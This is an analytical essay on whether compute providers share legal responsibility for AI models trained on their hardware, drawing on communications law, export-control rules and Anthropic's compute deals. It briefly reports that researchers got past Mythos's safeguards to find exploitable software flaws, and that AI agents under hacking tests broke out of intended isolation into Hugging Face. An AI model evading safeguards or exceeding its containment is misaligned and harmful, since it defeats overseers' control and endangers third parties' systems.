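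Another federal law imposes the same duty on companies that carry information and companies that process it. Providers that learn of child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and the U.S. Code applies this duty to both communication services and remote computing services.

### Fewer duties on the processing side

In communications law, the boundary mainly determined which companies were regulated as carriers. Besides treating customers alike, carriers must charge reasonable prices, let other carriers connect to their networks and pay into a fund that subsidises telephone service. Companies on the processing side had none of these duties. In 1988 the FCC also kept them exempt from interstate access charges, the fees that long-distance carriers pay to local telephone companies. The law that requires carriers to build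 networks that police can wiretap does not apply to companies "insofar as they are engaged in providing information services", according to the U.S. Code's *Definitions*.

A training run is not carriage, as critics of the carriage analogy argue, because its central stage fails the 1996 test. But that doesn't mean compute providers should bear more responsibility than carriers. For half a century, companies were usually better off if they could show they were processing information, which is why AT&T tried so hard to show it in 1995. The FCC drew the boundary to stop telephone monopolies from dominating a competitive industry, so it offers very little guidance on who should be held responsible for a dangerous product.

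The history doesn't help providers much. Carriers are excused partly because they must accept everybody's messages. The D.C. Circuit agreed that sellers of enhanced services were not carriers, largely because they could choose their customers. A company with that freedom can't say the law forced it to serve a particular developer. It would have to rely on other arguments, such as the one that protected the lessor of a typewriter.

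The economic case for not regulating processing has also weakened. In 1980 the FCC considered the market for enhanced services "truly competitive". Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, calculates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google now hold two-thirds of the cloud market, which he calls "unregulated". He wants Congress to require cloud companies to treat customers neutrally and to identify them, as telephone companies already must under the robocall rules. BIS issued its November 2026 rule on foreign data centres without a change in communications law, because the rule rests on export-control powers, which do not depend on whether a company is a carrier.

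## Does it matter that the provider's machines do the work?

Communications law treats a training run as processing, but it gives no reason to hold a processor responsible for the result. Critics of the carriage analogy have a reason of their own, which is that the provider's chips made the model. The argument from execution goes as follows:

1. A carrier delivers what the customer sent and leaves the content as it was.
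2. A compute provider's machines turn the customer's data into something new, the weights of a model.
3. Whoever performs such a transformation takes part in it.
4. So the provider took part in making the model and shares responsibility for it.

The first two steps are mostly sound. Carriers alter signals in transit but restore them before delivery, whereas nothing turns weights back into text. The third step is much weaker.

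### Who performs the transformation?

The provider's chips do the computation in the sense that a drill makes a hole. It takes a further argument to show that the company that owns the chips does it too, and that company decided very little. The developer's code determines every operation, and the chips carry each one out automatically.

An employee who falsifies accounts on a manager's orders still takes part in the fraud, and a defender of the argument could say the same of a machine that follows instructions. But the employee understands the entries and could refuse to make them, and a chip can do neither. If the provider takes part, it does so through its people, who sign the contract, keep the power on and perhaps send an engineer to help. The company may well be responsible for those decisions, but they are separate from the arithmetic that step three is about.

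Step three also covers the other work that data centres do, such as calculating payroll or rendering films, and there it can lead to implausible conclusions. If an accountant uses rented computers to turn true sales figures into false ones, the machines transform data as thoroughly as they would in a training run, yet hardly anyone would say that the cloud company helped commit the fraud.

In Anderson's case, two judges compared the telephone company to a firm that leases out a typewriter. Unlike a typewriter, which prints only what somebody types, a training cluster produces a trillion numbers that nobody typed. But this difference mostly shows that the developer can't fully foresee the result, and the provider can't foresee it either and has less influence over it. The same opinion contrasted telephone companies with media that process information before putting it out. That kind of processing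 involves judgement about the content, however, because media companies decide what to publish.

Automation doesn't excuse everything, though. Suppose a burglar uses a kiosk that copies any door key from a photograph. The machine did exactly as the burglar asked, but people would reasonably blame the owner for offering copies to anyone without checking whose key it was. They would blame the owner just as much if the kiosk only took orders and a locksmith elsewhere cut the keys, because their complaint is about how the owner set up the service.

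### Tools, factories and laboratories

Other trades have long supplied machines that do a customer's work, and their responsibility for the outcome varies a lot.

A shop that hires out drills has to supply sound ones, but it isn't responsible for the holes customers make. A compute provider is more like a workshop that rents out time on its lathes, because the machines stay in the owner's building and the owner keeps them running. The customer still decides what to make, but the workshop's owner, unlike the hire shop, can switch off a lathe halfway through a job.

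An owner who hires out a machine with an operator can be responsible for the operator's carelessness. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith*, which the House of Lords decided in 1946, a dock authority had hired out a crane and its driver to a firm that loaded ships. The driver carelessly injured a man. Although the hire contract said that the driver counted as the firm's employee, the judges held the dock authority responsible because the firm could tell him which loads to move but not how to work the controls. On the same reasoning, if the firm had ordered him to move stolen goods, the firm would have been responsible for the order.

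A contract manufacturer does far more of the work, building a product to the customer's drawings with its own machines, materials and staff. Yet American courts generally excuse a contractor who carefully follows the customer's plans when the plans turn out to be dangerous, unless the danger is so obvious that a competent contractor would have refused the job. This is probably the best counterexample to step three, since the manufacturer performs the whole transformation and still usually isn't liable for the design. The exception for obvious dangers rests on the assumption that the manufacturer has read the drawings, whereas a compute provider usually hasn't read the developer's code.

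A laboratory that runs a customer's experiment tends to bear more responsibility than a manufacturer, even when the customer wrote the protocol. US rules for the animal and cell studies that support drug applications require the laboratory to appoint a study director, who is responsible for the technical conduct of the study even if another company commissioned it. Laboratories bear more responsibility partly because their scientists can see what they are handling and make decisions throughout the work, and partly because the materials can be dangerous and would call for care whoever handled them.

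The answers in these cases differ because of who designed the work, who supervised it, and whether the supplier's staff had to use their own judgement. The supplier's equipment does the work in every case, so that can't explain the difference.

| Case | Who designs the work | Who supervises it | What the supplier's staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired drill | Customer | Customer | Maintain the drill |
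| Crane with driver | Customer chooses the loads | The driver, for how the crane moves | Operate the crane |
| Contract manufacturer | Customer | Manufacturer | Make the product |
| Contract laboratory | Customer, often with the laboratory's advice | Laboratory | Carry out the experiment and record the results |
| Bare machines | Developer | Developer | Keep the hardware running |
| Managed cluster | Developer | Developer, while the provider's software handles failures | Keep the hardware and the scheduling software running |
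| Training service | Largely the provider | Largely the provider | Write the training code and perhaps advise on its use |

### From bare machines to a training service

A provider of bare machines is in much the same position as the workshop owner.

On a managed cluster, the provider's scheduling software also determines how the work is done, as a crane driver does. If the software loses a week of training progress, the provider should answer for that, but the provider has no more influence over what the model learns than a provider of bare machines.

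The comparison with a workshop fails for a training service. Suppose a customer uploads fraudulent emails, and the provider's own code uses them to adapt the provider's own model. The provider has designed most of the process and supplied the main ingredient, so it is closer to the laboratory, or even to a joint author of the result. Heim and colleagues' proposed scheme doesn't focus on cases like this, though they note that the same oversight could help if governments also wanted to regulate services that offer ready-made models. They aim to make very large training runs visible to governments, and how much the provider contributed matters less for that purpose.

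A single contract can also cover several of these categories, because large customers often get help from the provider's engineers. An engineer who replaces a faulty chip is doing maintenance, one who rewrites part of the training code to run faster on the provider's chips is contributing to the run, and one who advises on which data to use is contributing to the model itself. BIS made a similar distinction in 2009 between computing capacity and non-public technical help. A sensible assessment of a provider's part in a model would therefore consider what its staff did as well as the type of service on the invoice.

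### How close the largest arrangements are

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed to sell its shares to the public in October 2026. Its main filing document, the S-1, gives an unusually detailed account of how one developer gets its computing power. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the purchase commitments and leases in the first amended version at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that cloud companies own the data centres and chips that Anthropic's models run on. Anthropic appears to use those machines mainly to develop models. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went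 on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers.

Some of these machines exist largely because of one customer. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over a decade for up to five gigawatts of capacity to train and run its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Amazon had already built Project Rainier, a very large cluster of its own Trainium2 chips, which Anthropic uses. On an earnings call in late 2025, Amazon said other customers would be able to use a similar design with the next chip, according to Statementdog's Chinese-language record of the call, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). When the two companies extended their partnership in November 2024, Anthropic said its engineers were working with Amazon's on future Trainium chips. OpenAI had a similar arrangement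 earlier with Microsoft, which in May 2020 announced a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips that it had built with OpenAI, for OpenAI's use alone.

In these cases the engineering help seems to go mostly from the developer to the provider. A developer that helps design a chip contributes to the provider's product, but this doesn't mean the provider has helped design the model. The collaboration does make the provider less like a company that leases typewriters, because a firm that adapts its hardware to one customer's training runs knows quite well what the hardware is for.

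Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic, own part of it and buy its models. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and may provide up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought about $5 billion under an agreement signed in April and has offered up to $15 billion more, available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed milestones for computing capacity. Amazon therefore provides more money as its customer's use of computing grows.

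Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Adding it Up* that Amazon's existing stake in Anthropic was worth $238.7 billion in Amazon's accounts at the end of September, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Gains on such a stake can exceed the profits from renting out computers. For the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic investments and $14.2 billion of operating income from its whole cloud business.

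Suppliers also carry part of the cost of the chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Broadcom, a chip company, leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as interest-bearing notes instead of cash. The notes exist only to cover that rent, and the interest, normally 9 percent a year, is added to the debt. If Anthropic never repaid the notes, Broadcom could lose a great deal of money without having run a training job.

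All this money gives the investors very little formal control. Anthropic's *S-1/A-3* (2026), a later version of the filing, describes a class of non-voting shares whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". A company owned by the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust can choose most of the directors. The financing agreements limit Amazon to 12 percent of the company and Google to 14.99 percent, although each can waive its own limit.

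These stakes do not mean that the providers helped make the model, since pension funds also own shares in developers without training anything. But the stakes weaken one defence of compute providers. BIS reasoned in 2009 that the provider is not the exporter of a customer's results because the customer gets the main benefit. With ownership limits of 12 and 14.99 percent, Anthropic's other shareholders still get most of the benefit, but a provider whose paper gains exceed its cloud profits has a financial interest in what its customer builds. Its stake also gives it a conflict of interest if it has to judge that customer's conduct. Amazon's milestone payments go a little further, because they encourage the customer to use more capacity.

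### How typical are these contracts?

Defenders of the carriage analogy can reply that these are a few extraordinary deals, which tell us little about renting out computers in general. The figures mostly support them. An investor tracker, AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), counts signed contracts for AI computing at their maximum value and attributes nearly nine-tenths of the total to two buyers. The providers have many other customers. In one earnings announcement, Amazon listed new cloud agreements with Visa, United Airlines, the NBA and AT&T, among others. None of these customers needs to share chip designers with Amazon or sell it a stake.

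Anthropic is also a smaller part of the big providers' business than readers might assume from the headline numbers. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon is about 19 percent of the cloud division's backlog of signed work. Spread over the life of each contract, however, Anthropic's commitments equal 1.5 percent of annual revenue at Amazon and 4.1 percent at Alphabet, Google's parent, according to Cape Fear Advisors' figures. By contrast, the Anthropic contract held by Nscale, a small provider, is worth about 23 times Nscale's revenue each year. Such a provider would find it very hard to refuse or cut off its main customer.

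Two companies can have a fairly distant relationship even under a huge contract. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, which develops competing models. SpaceXAI will earn about $3.1 billion a month when all the capacity is ready. Zinner explains that either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. SpaceXAI can therefore drop its customer, which a telephone company generally can't do.

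So the reply answers any claim that compute providers as a group are partners in their customers' models, but it helps providers less in the cases people worry about most. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI research was happening at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them. They want their proposed rules to cover providers that are part of a developer or closely tied to one, so that a developer can't avoid oversight by calling its rented computing internal.

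But a provider's closeness to a developer is a poor guide to risk. At an assumed price of three dollars per chip-hour, the 145-day run would cost a little over $200 million, or about two days of the SpaceXAI bill. A developer could buy that much computing with no tie to the provider beyond the contract. A developer with something to hide would probably prefer that arrangement, since a provider that had shared engineers with it or invested in it would know more about its plans. If governments placed duties only on providers with close ties to a developer, they would miss the customers with the strongest reasons to avoid attention.

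### Contribution and control

Suppose the developer in the 145-day example bought the 20,000 chips and paid the same provider to house them, supply power and replace broken parts. The provider's machines would no longer do the work, but its staff would do the same jobs and it could still switch everything off. It is hard to see why the provider should bear less responsibility just because it no longer owned the chips.

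Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), and is working on its own chips, according to The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*. It already leases equipment from Broadcom. If owning the machines were enough to create responsibility, Broadcom would share responsibility for any model trained on that equipment, although its role is to supply and finance it.

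A provider that moves from renting out bare machines to selling a training service still owns and uses the same chips, but it now writes the training procedure and supplies the starting model. Its responsibility should clearly rise. Doing the computation therefore seems to matter only when the provider also contributes to the design of the training, and a provider of bare machines contributes very little to that.

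Execution is a better sign of control. A shop that hires out a drill loses control of it when the customer leaves, but a compute provider keeps the machines in its own building and can stop the run on any of the 145 days. It could do so even if it only housed the developer's chips. That power is a reasonable basis for a duty to stop a run when a public authority gives notice, much as a telephone company must cut off a gambling line. It is a much weaker basis for liability for what the finished model does, because the provider cannot shut the model down once the developer has moved the weights elsewhere.

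## Does it matter that training leaves a lasting product?

A telephone network keeps no record of what two people said after they hang up, but a training run leaves a two-terabyte file that may outlast the contract, the cluster and even the provider. Critics of the carriage analogy can use this difference to argue against it. Unlike the argument about whose machines do the work, this one applies as much to a provider of bare machines as to one that sells a training service.

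In the earlier example, a gang attacks a hospital with the model from the 145-day run. Suppose the developer downloaded the weights on day 145, and three years later a departing employee sold a copy to the gang. Running the model takes far less equipment than training it did, since 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold all the weights. Each further copy costs no more than a disk, and the weights do not wear out. The provider cleared its disks long ago and has since rented the chips to other people, so it has nothing left to switch off that would stop the gang.

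If a telephone company learns that a customer is defrauding pensioners, it can disconnect him and the calls stop. But if a compute provider learns that a former customer is committing the same fraud with a model trained on its machines, it can't do anything about the model. It could have prevented the harm only before the weights left its machines, so on this argument it should take more care during that period than a carrier has to take with any one call.

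How much force this has depends on where the weights are.

| Where the weights are | Who can stop the model from running |
|---|---|
| On the provider's machines, which run the model for the developer's users | The developer or the provider |
| On the developer's own machines | The developer |
| On a thief's disks | Perhaps another compute provider, if the thief has to rent chips |
| On a public website | Nobody, once enough people have downloaded them |

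A provider that still hosts the model, as in the first row, is in much the same position as the telephone company. The argument is about the other three rows, and about the moment when a model moves from the first row to one of them.

### Files and parcels last too

Defenders of the analogy can reply that messages also leave lasting products. In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted design files online for a pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. Within days, the State Department told the group to take the files down because publishing them might count as exporting weapons data without a licence. By then people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times. The files were copyable, permanent and dangerous, and internet companies had carried every copy, but the department wrote to the group, not to those companies.

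Parcel carriers deliver lasting and dangerous objects every day, and the law gives them limited duties. Under US rules on hazardous materials, a carrier may rely on the shipper's description of what is in the box unless it knows, or a reasonable person would know, that the description is wrong. Federal law forbids a carrier to transport a gun if it has reasonable cause to believe the shipment is illegal. A carrier that delivers a gun must also get a written acknowledgement from the recipient, but it is not responsible for what the recipient does with the gun afterwards.

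Federal prosecutors tried to go further with FedEx. In July 2014 a grand jury in San Francisco indicted the company for conspiring to distribute controlled drugs, because it had delivered pills for online pharmacies that sold to people no doctor had examined. Prosecutors alleged that officials had been warning FedEx about such pharmacies since 2004, and that its drivers had complained of buyers stopping delivery vans on the road to demand packages. They also alleged that FedEx had special credit rules for online pharmacies because so many closed without paying their bills. The company faced a possible fine of $1.6 billion.

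FedEx replied that it carried about 10 million sealed packages a day and could not know what was in them. It said it had repeatedly asked the government for a list of illegal pharmacies so that it could refuse their packages. The case went to trial before a judge, without a jury, in June 2016, and prosecutors dropped it within the first week. Judge Charles Breyer said the company was factually innocent. Its rival UPS had avoided prosecution over similar deliveries in 2013 by paying $40 million and agreeing to monitor such customers.

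The case against FedEx collapsed in its first week, so it is poor evidence of what the law requires. The prosecutors' theory is still informative, because it relied on what FedEx supposedly knew about particular customers, as courts did in telegram cases. The danger of the pills explains why prosecutors cared, but their theory didn't depend on that danger or on the pills still existing after delivery.

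So lasting products don't distinguish compute providers from carriers as sharply as critics suppose. A better distinction is that a carrier's parcel exists before the carrier touches it. If FedEx turns away a box of pills, the pharmacy still has the pills, whereas if a provider turns away the 145-day run, the developer has its text and code but no model. A compute provider's refusal can therefore prevent a dangerous model from existing. This difference matters less if the developer can go to another provider, so it matters most for runs that need more chips than most companies can supply.

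Even that distinction doesn't show who should be liable for later harm. A contract manufacturer also makes lasting products, yet courts usually excuse it when the customer's design was at fault. The law deals with long-lived products mainly by deciding how long the maker stays responsible. In 1994, for example, Congress barred most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft once the plane or the part in question is 18 years old. A product's lifespan affects how long someone is liable for it, but not whether that is the designer or the manufacturer.

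### The 2009 answer

Export control is the area of law where a government has had to decide what a compute provider owes for the product itself, rather than the service. BIS has given several answers, not all of them consistent.

In its 2009 opinion BIS decided that a cloud provider is not the exporter of its customers' results. Otherwise the provider would have had to check whether each result needed a licence before a foreign customer took it away. BIS reasoned as follows:

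1. An exporter has to be in the United States and to hold the power that a "principal party in interest" has over whether an item goes abroad.
2. A principal party in interest is someone who gets the primary benefit of the transaction, in money or otherwise.
3. When a customer sends its results abroad, the customer gets that benefit and the provider does not.
4. The provider is therefore not the exporter, unless it is acting as the customer's agent.

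The inquiry concerned foreign customers, and BIS added that they can't be the exporters either, because they aren't in the United States. On this reasoning, the results could leave the country without anyone being the exporter. That may have seemed harmless when the typical result was the output of a routine program run on data the customer supplied. But model weights are also data produced by a customer's use of the computers, so a provider could have relied on the same opinion when a foreign developer downloaded a finished model.

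The opinion's exception for providers that knowingly help weapons projects comes from a rule that covers services as well as goods, so it didn't matter that the provider had shipped nothing. Under this rule, knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability" as well as certainty, so a provider can't avoid it by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion. But BIS did not require providers to investigate, or even to ask about a customer's nationality.

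Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. BIS took a similar view of software. A company could let foreigners use a program on its US server without exporting anything, as long as they could not download the program or otherwise obtain its code. In both cases BIS asked whether the company had sent something abroad, and remote use did not count as doing so.

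### Red flag 28

In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) made model weights a controlled item. BIS had controlled advanced chips since 2022, but companies had been getting around those controls by buying through subsidiaries in other countries. BIS thought weights posed a greater danger because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere in the world immediately.

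The rule created a new export classification, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers keep the weights private. Sending such weights to any country required a licence, with exceptions for trusted destinations. The control also covered weights that a developer had trained abroad, if the data centre used chips under US export control. A note in the regulatory text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), extends this to foreign-made weights that somebody later modified, for instance by further training or by storing them less precisely to save space.

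For compute providers, the important part was an addition to BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance. This guidance lists red flags, which are circumstances that should make a company stop and ask questions before it goes ahead with a deal. Number 28 was about renting out computers for training. The 145-day run uses exactly 10^26 operations, so suppose that it goes on for one more day and that the developer's headquarters are in Israel. The provider would have reasoned as follows:

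1. *Is this a model that the rule controls?* The run now exceeds 10^26 operations and the developer plans to keep the weights private, so they fall under 4E091.
2. *Where is the customer based?* The warning did not apply to companies whose headquarters, and whose ultimate parent's headquarters, were in the United States or 18 allied places such as Canada, Japan and Taiwan. Israel was not among them. The location of the computers made no difference at this step.
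3. *What is the risk?* BIS presumed a "substantial risk" that the weights would go somewhere that required a licence, "due to their digital nature".
4. *What would that mean for the provider?* If the weights went there without a licence, the provider would have "aided and abetted" a violation.
5. *What should it do?* It should ask whether the developer intends to export the model. If the answer is yes, it should apply for a licence or tell the developer, before the export, that the developer has to get one.

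BIS relied mainly on the presumption at the third step. It inferred the risk from where the company was based and from how easily weights can be moved, without needing evidence that this particular developer was careless or dishonest. This inference applies the persistence argument in regulation.

The warning also changed the provider's position without making it the exporter. Under the 2009 opinion the provider was a bystander to whatever the customer did with the results, but red flag 28 made it a possible accomplice. Asking the customer a question and passing on the rules would largely clear it. A dishonest developer could have lied in reply, but a provider that asked nothing would have found it hard to plead ignorance, since BIS had just told it what to suspect.

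Red flag 28 was formally only guidance, and other parts of the rule were stricter. Companies in the 18 allied places could buy advanced chips without a licence if they certified, among other things, that they would not rent the chips out to train controlled models for customers based elsewhere, unless BIS agreed. A French provider using this exception therefore had to refuse such a job or get permission, while a US provider had to ask a question. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025), a commentary on the rule's withdrawal, argues that even the American version in effect restricted what cloud companies could do for Chinese developers.

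BIS required no licence for weights that the developer had published, and it put no new limits on using a model over the internet. Nobody can recall a published model, but exempting published weights is still consistent with a worry about lasting copies, because a licence can't restrict a file that anyone can already download. BIS tried to control models after they exist and before they spread, when a compute provider is often one of the few companies involved.

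### A rule on the books that nobody enforced

Companies did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under the Trump administration, said in a press release that it was withdrawing the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. Commerce left the text in the regulations, so a provider that read them would still have found red flag 28.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and Congress can reject them. The GAO answered on 12 May 2026 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), and treated the press release as two separate acts. One of them, the withdrawal, was only a plan, because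 Commerce had not taken the legal steps to repeal the rule. The department's documents were inconsistent on this point, since the web version of the press release said Commerce had "announced" a rescission and the PDF said it had "initiated" one.

Commerce argued that by issuing the instruction not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it was merely telling the public how it would use its discretion. The GAO disagreed because the instruction was definite and applied to every company that the AI Diffusion Rule covered. It therefore considered the instruction itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that companies relying on the press release were taking a risk. The AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and the government has five years to pursue export violations, so a later administration could decide to enforce it.

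BIS formally rescinded the rule in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, and stated that nobody had ever enforced it. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed the 4E091 classification along with most of the rest of the rule. Red flag 28 applied only to models in that classification, so it no longer applies to any model, and cloud providers have no current duty under it.

BIS's replacement, the November rule, bases its licence requirement on how much computing power a data centre supplies to companies based in China and certain other countries, and does not mention the finished model. The limit is a total processing performance of 12 million. A chip's total processing performance is roughly the trillions of operations it does per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip from the 145-day example, working with 16-bit numbers, scores 16,000, so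 about 750 of them would reach the limit. That many chips would need more than ten years to do 10^26 operations. BIS has therefore replaced a control on very large models with a much lower limit on access to machines, which applies to running models as well as training them.

This may be the more practical approach, since a data centre stays in one place and weights do not. But if a company that is not based in one of the listed countries trains a model, the November rule does not cover the weights afterwards. There was also no replacement for eighteen months. National Law Review warned in May 2025 that Chinese developers could again use lawfully purchased chips through the cloud. The ban on knowingly helping weapons projects remained, however, and BIS reminded companies of existing restrictions of that kind in the same month.

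### When using a model counted as exporting it

BIS went furthest in a letter to a single company, Anthropic, on 12 June 2026. The letter required a licence for any export of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as covering access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to press reports, another company had told officials that researchers could get round the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

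Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched off the models for everyone. On 26 June Commerce granted an exemption for the Mythos model to certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Both models were generally available again on 1 July.

Mayer Brown, a law firm, says Commerce departed from earlier practice in two ways. It treated the model itself as the controlled item, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule had covered only the model's weights, and it treated remote use as a form of export. Treating remote use as export conflicts with opinions that BIS gave in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website. The firm also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that would give BIS power over remote access, as a sign that Congress did not think BIS already had it. A customer with employees in Canada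 sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

The letter was addressed to a developer, but its reasoning would also affect companies that host models for developers. Suppose the provider in the 145-day example keeps the weights on its machines and runs the model for the developer's users. Under the older opinions, nothing was exported when a user in Lyon typed a question. If remote use is an export, each such question might be one. The host might then need to know which users are foreign, although BIS said in 2009 that providers did not have to ask. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, a company could need a licence even for foreign employees who maintain AI infrastructure. It also offers a narrower reading, in which Commerce was concerned only with the dangerous things these particular models could produce.

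On the broad reading, export law would treat a user who takes nothing away the same as one who downloads the weights, so it would no longer matter whether training leaves a lasting product. That seems a mistake, because the government can reverse a decision to allow remote access but not a decision to release weights. Anthropic could withdraw its models from the whole world because it had not published their weights. If a developer had published the weights, the same letter would have achieved very little.

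### A deadline and a record

The lasting product matters to a compute provider mainly because the provider must act before the developer copies it. A duty to cut off a telephone line can work slowly, because the harm comes from continuing calls and stopping them next week still prevents most of it. Illinois Bell gave its gambling customer eight days' notice, and a court then kept the lines open while it heard the case. Given the same notice, an AI developer with something to hide could copy its two-terabyte model in the first half hour.

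A duty to stop a training run would therefore have to follow a different order from the gambling statute. The provider would block transfers out of its storage before telling the customer, who could then challenge the decision. Even that might be too late. By day 100, a developer who expected trouble could have copied out a checkpoint with 69 percent of the training complete, so the provider can act most effectively before the run starts.

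Blocking a legitimate customer is expensive. At three dollars per chip-hour, the 20,000 chips cost $1.44 million for each idle day, and the delay may cost the developer much more if competitors are close behind. Persistence reduces some of the damage, because a developer who wins the dispute can resume training from the last checkpoint. A campaign that loses its telephones before an election can't get the lost days back. A short freeze followed by a quick hearing is therefore easier to justify for a training run than for a telephone line.

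People can also trace the finished weights. A provider can record when a two-terabyte file left its storage, and where it went, without opening the file. If police find a model on the gang's computers three years later, they can compare it with the developer's original. An exact copy is easy to recognise, and even a modified one may be identifiable, because further training often changes each weight only a little. The provider's record would then help to show how the model got out. Keeping such a record is close to what the law already requires of a carrier that delivers a gun, which has to get a signature but does not have to supervise the owner.

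Telephone companies keep toll records for 18 months, which suits calls, whose consequences usually appear quickly. That period would be too short for a model that somebody steals in its third year. Five years, the time the government has to pursue export violations, would be a better starting point, and storing a few lines about each large transfer for that long would cost a provider almost nothing.

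## Do the dangers of some models justify heavier duties?

Kidnappers use telephones to demand ransom and bombers use them to talk to each other, yet hardly anyone wants the telephone company to approve calls in advance. Critics of the carriage analogy reply that a caller can do limited damage with a telephone line, but a customer with enough rented chips might train a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon or breaks into the computer systems of thousands of hospitals at once. They conclude that a company whose service makes such models possible owes the public more care than a telephone company does.

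The better argument for heavier duties is based on what the service adds. An argument based only on the size of the harms fails, because terrorists have used telephones to organise attacks that killed thousands of people. Two chemists on the phone can share only what they already know, whereas a dangerous model can give its users skills that nobody they know has. People who study AI risk call this extra help uplift, and measure it against what the same person could do with a search engine and some textbooks.

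Precautions should also be in proportion to expected harm, which is the chance of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a provider spends $50,000 investigating the customer behind a $200 million training contract, and a sufficiently dangerous model could do $10 billion of damage. The investigation is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that damage by at least 1 in 200,000 ($50,000 ÷ $10 billion). By contrast, if one telephone call in a million leads to a $10,000 fraud, the expected harm per call is one cent, which is less than any human check would cost.

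This sum assumes that investigating customers does reduce the danger, and that is the harder thing to show.

### What the leading models can do

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The simulation was easier than a real attack because the network had no defenders. In July, AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) broke into a real company, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

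The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commission from a large panel of experts, noted in February 2026 that several developers had added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices real help. That same month, the research group Active Site published a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks resembling those needed to make a virus from its genetic code. The core tasks were completed by 5.2 percent of those with access to AI models and 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones are far better, so it is weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

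Few of the models that people train on rented chips can do any of this, so the severity argument applies to few customers. Dangerous abilities are also hard to separate from useful ones, since a model that finds software flaws for an attacker can also find them for a company that wants to fix them.

### Compute as a stand-in for danger

To act on these dangers before a training run, a provider or government would need to know what the model will be able to do, which nobody knows. Developers can predict fairly well how much a model's average error will fall as they add compute, but they are much worse at predicting when it will become able to break into a computer. They find that out by testing it.

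Lawmakers therefore use the amount of compute as a stand-in. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and California and New York later adopted the same figure. The European Union uses 10^25. Compute suits this purpose because a provider can estimate it before a run begins from the number of chips and days, and almost no small company comes near these limits. Lennart Heim, who also co-wrote the proposal to oversee AI through compute providers, argued with Leonie Koessler in 2024 that a compute threshold works as a first filter to pick out models that need a closer look, but should not by itself determine what safety measures a model needs.

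The filter gets worse with time. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months. December 2026 is 38 months after Biden's order, so if that pace has continued:

2^(38 ÷ 8) ≈ 27

10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 operations

The legal threshold has not changed since 2023, but a developer who would have needed the whole 145-day run that year to reach some dangerous ability could now reach it in five to six days on the same chips.

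In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had built R1 from an earlier model, V3, which uses about 37 billion of its weights on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. DeepSeek said the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost only $294,000.

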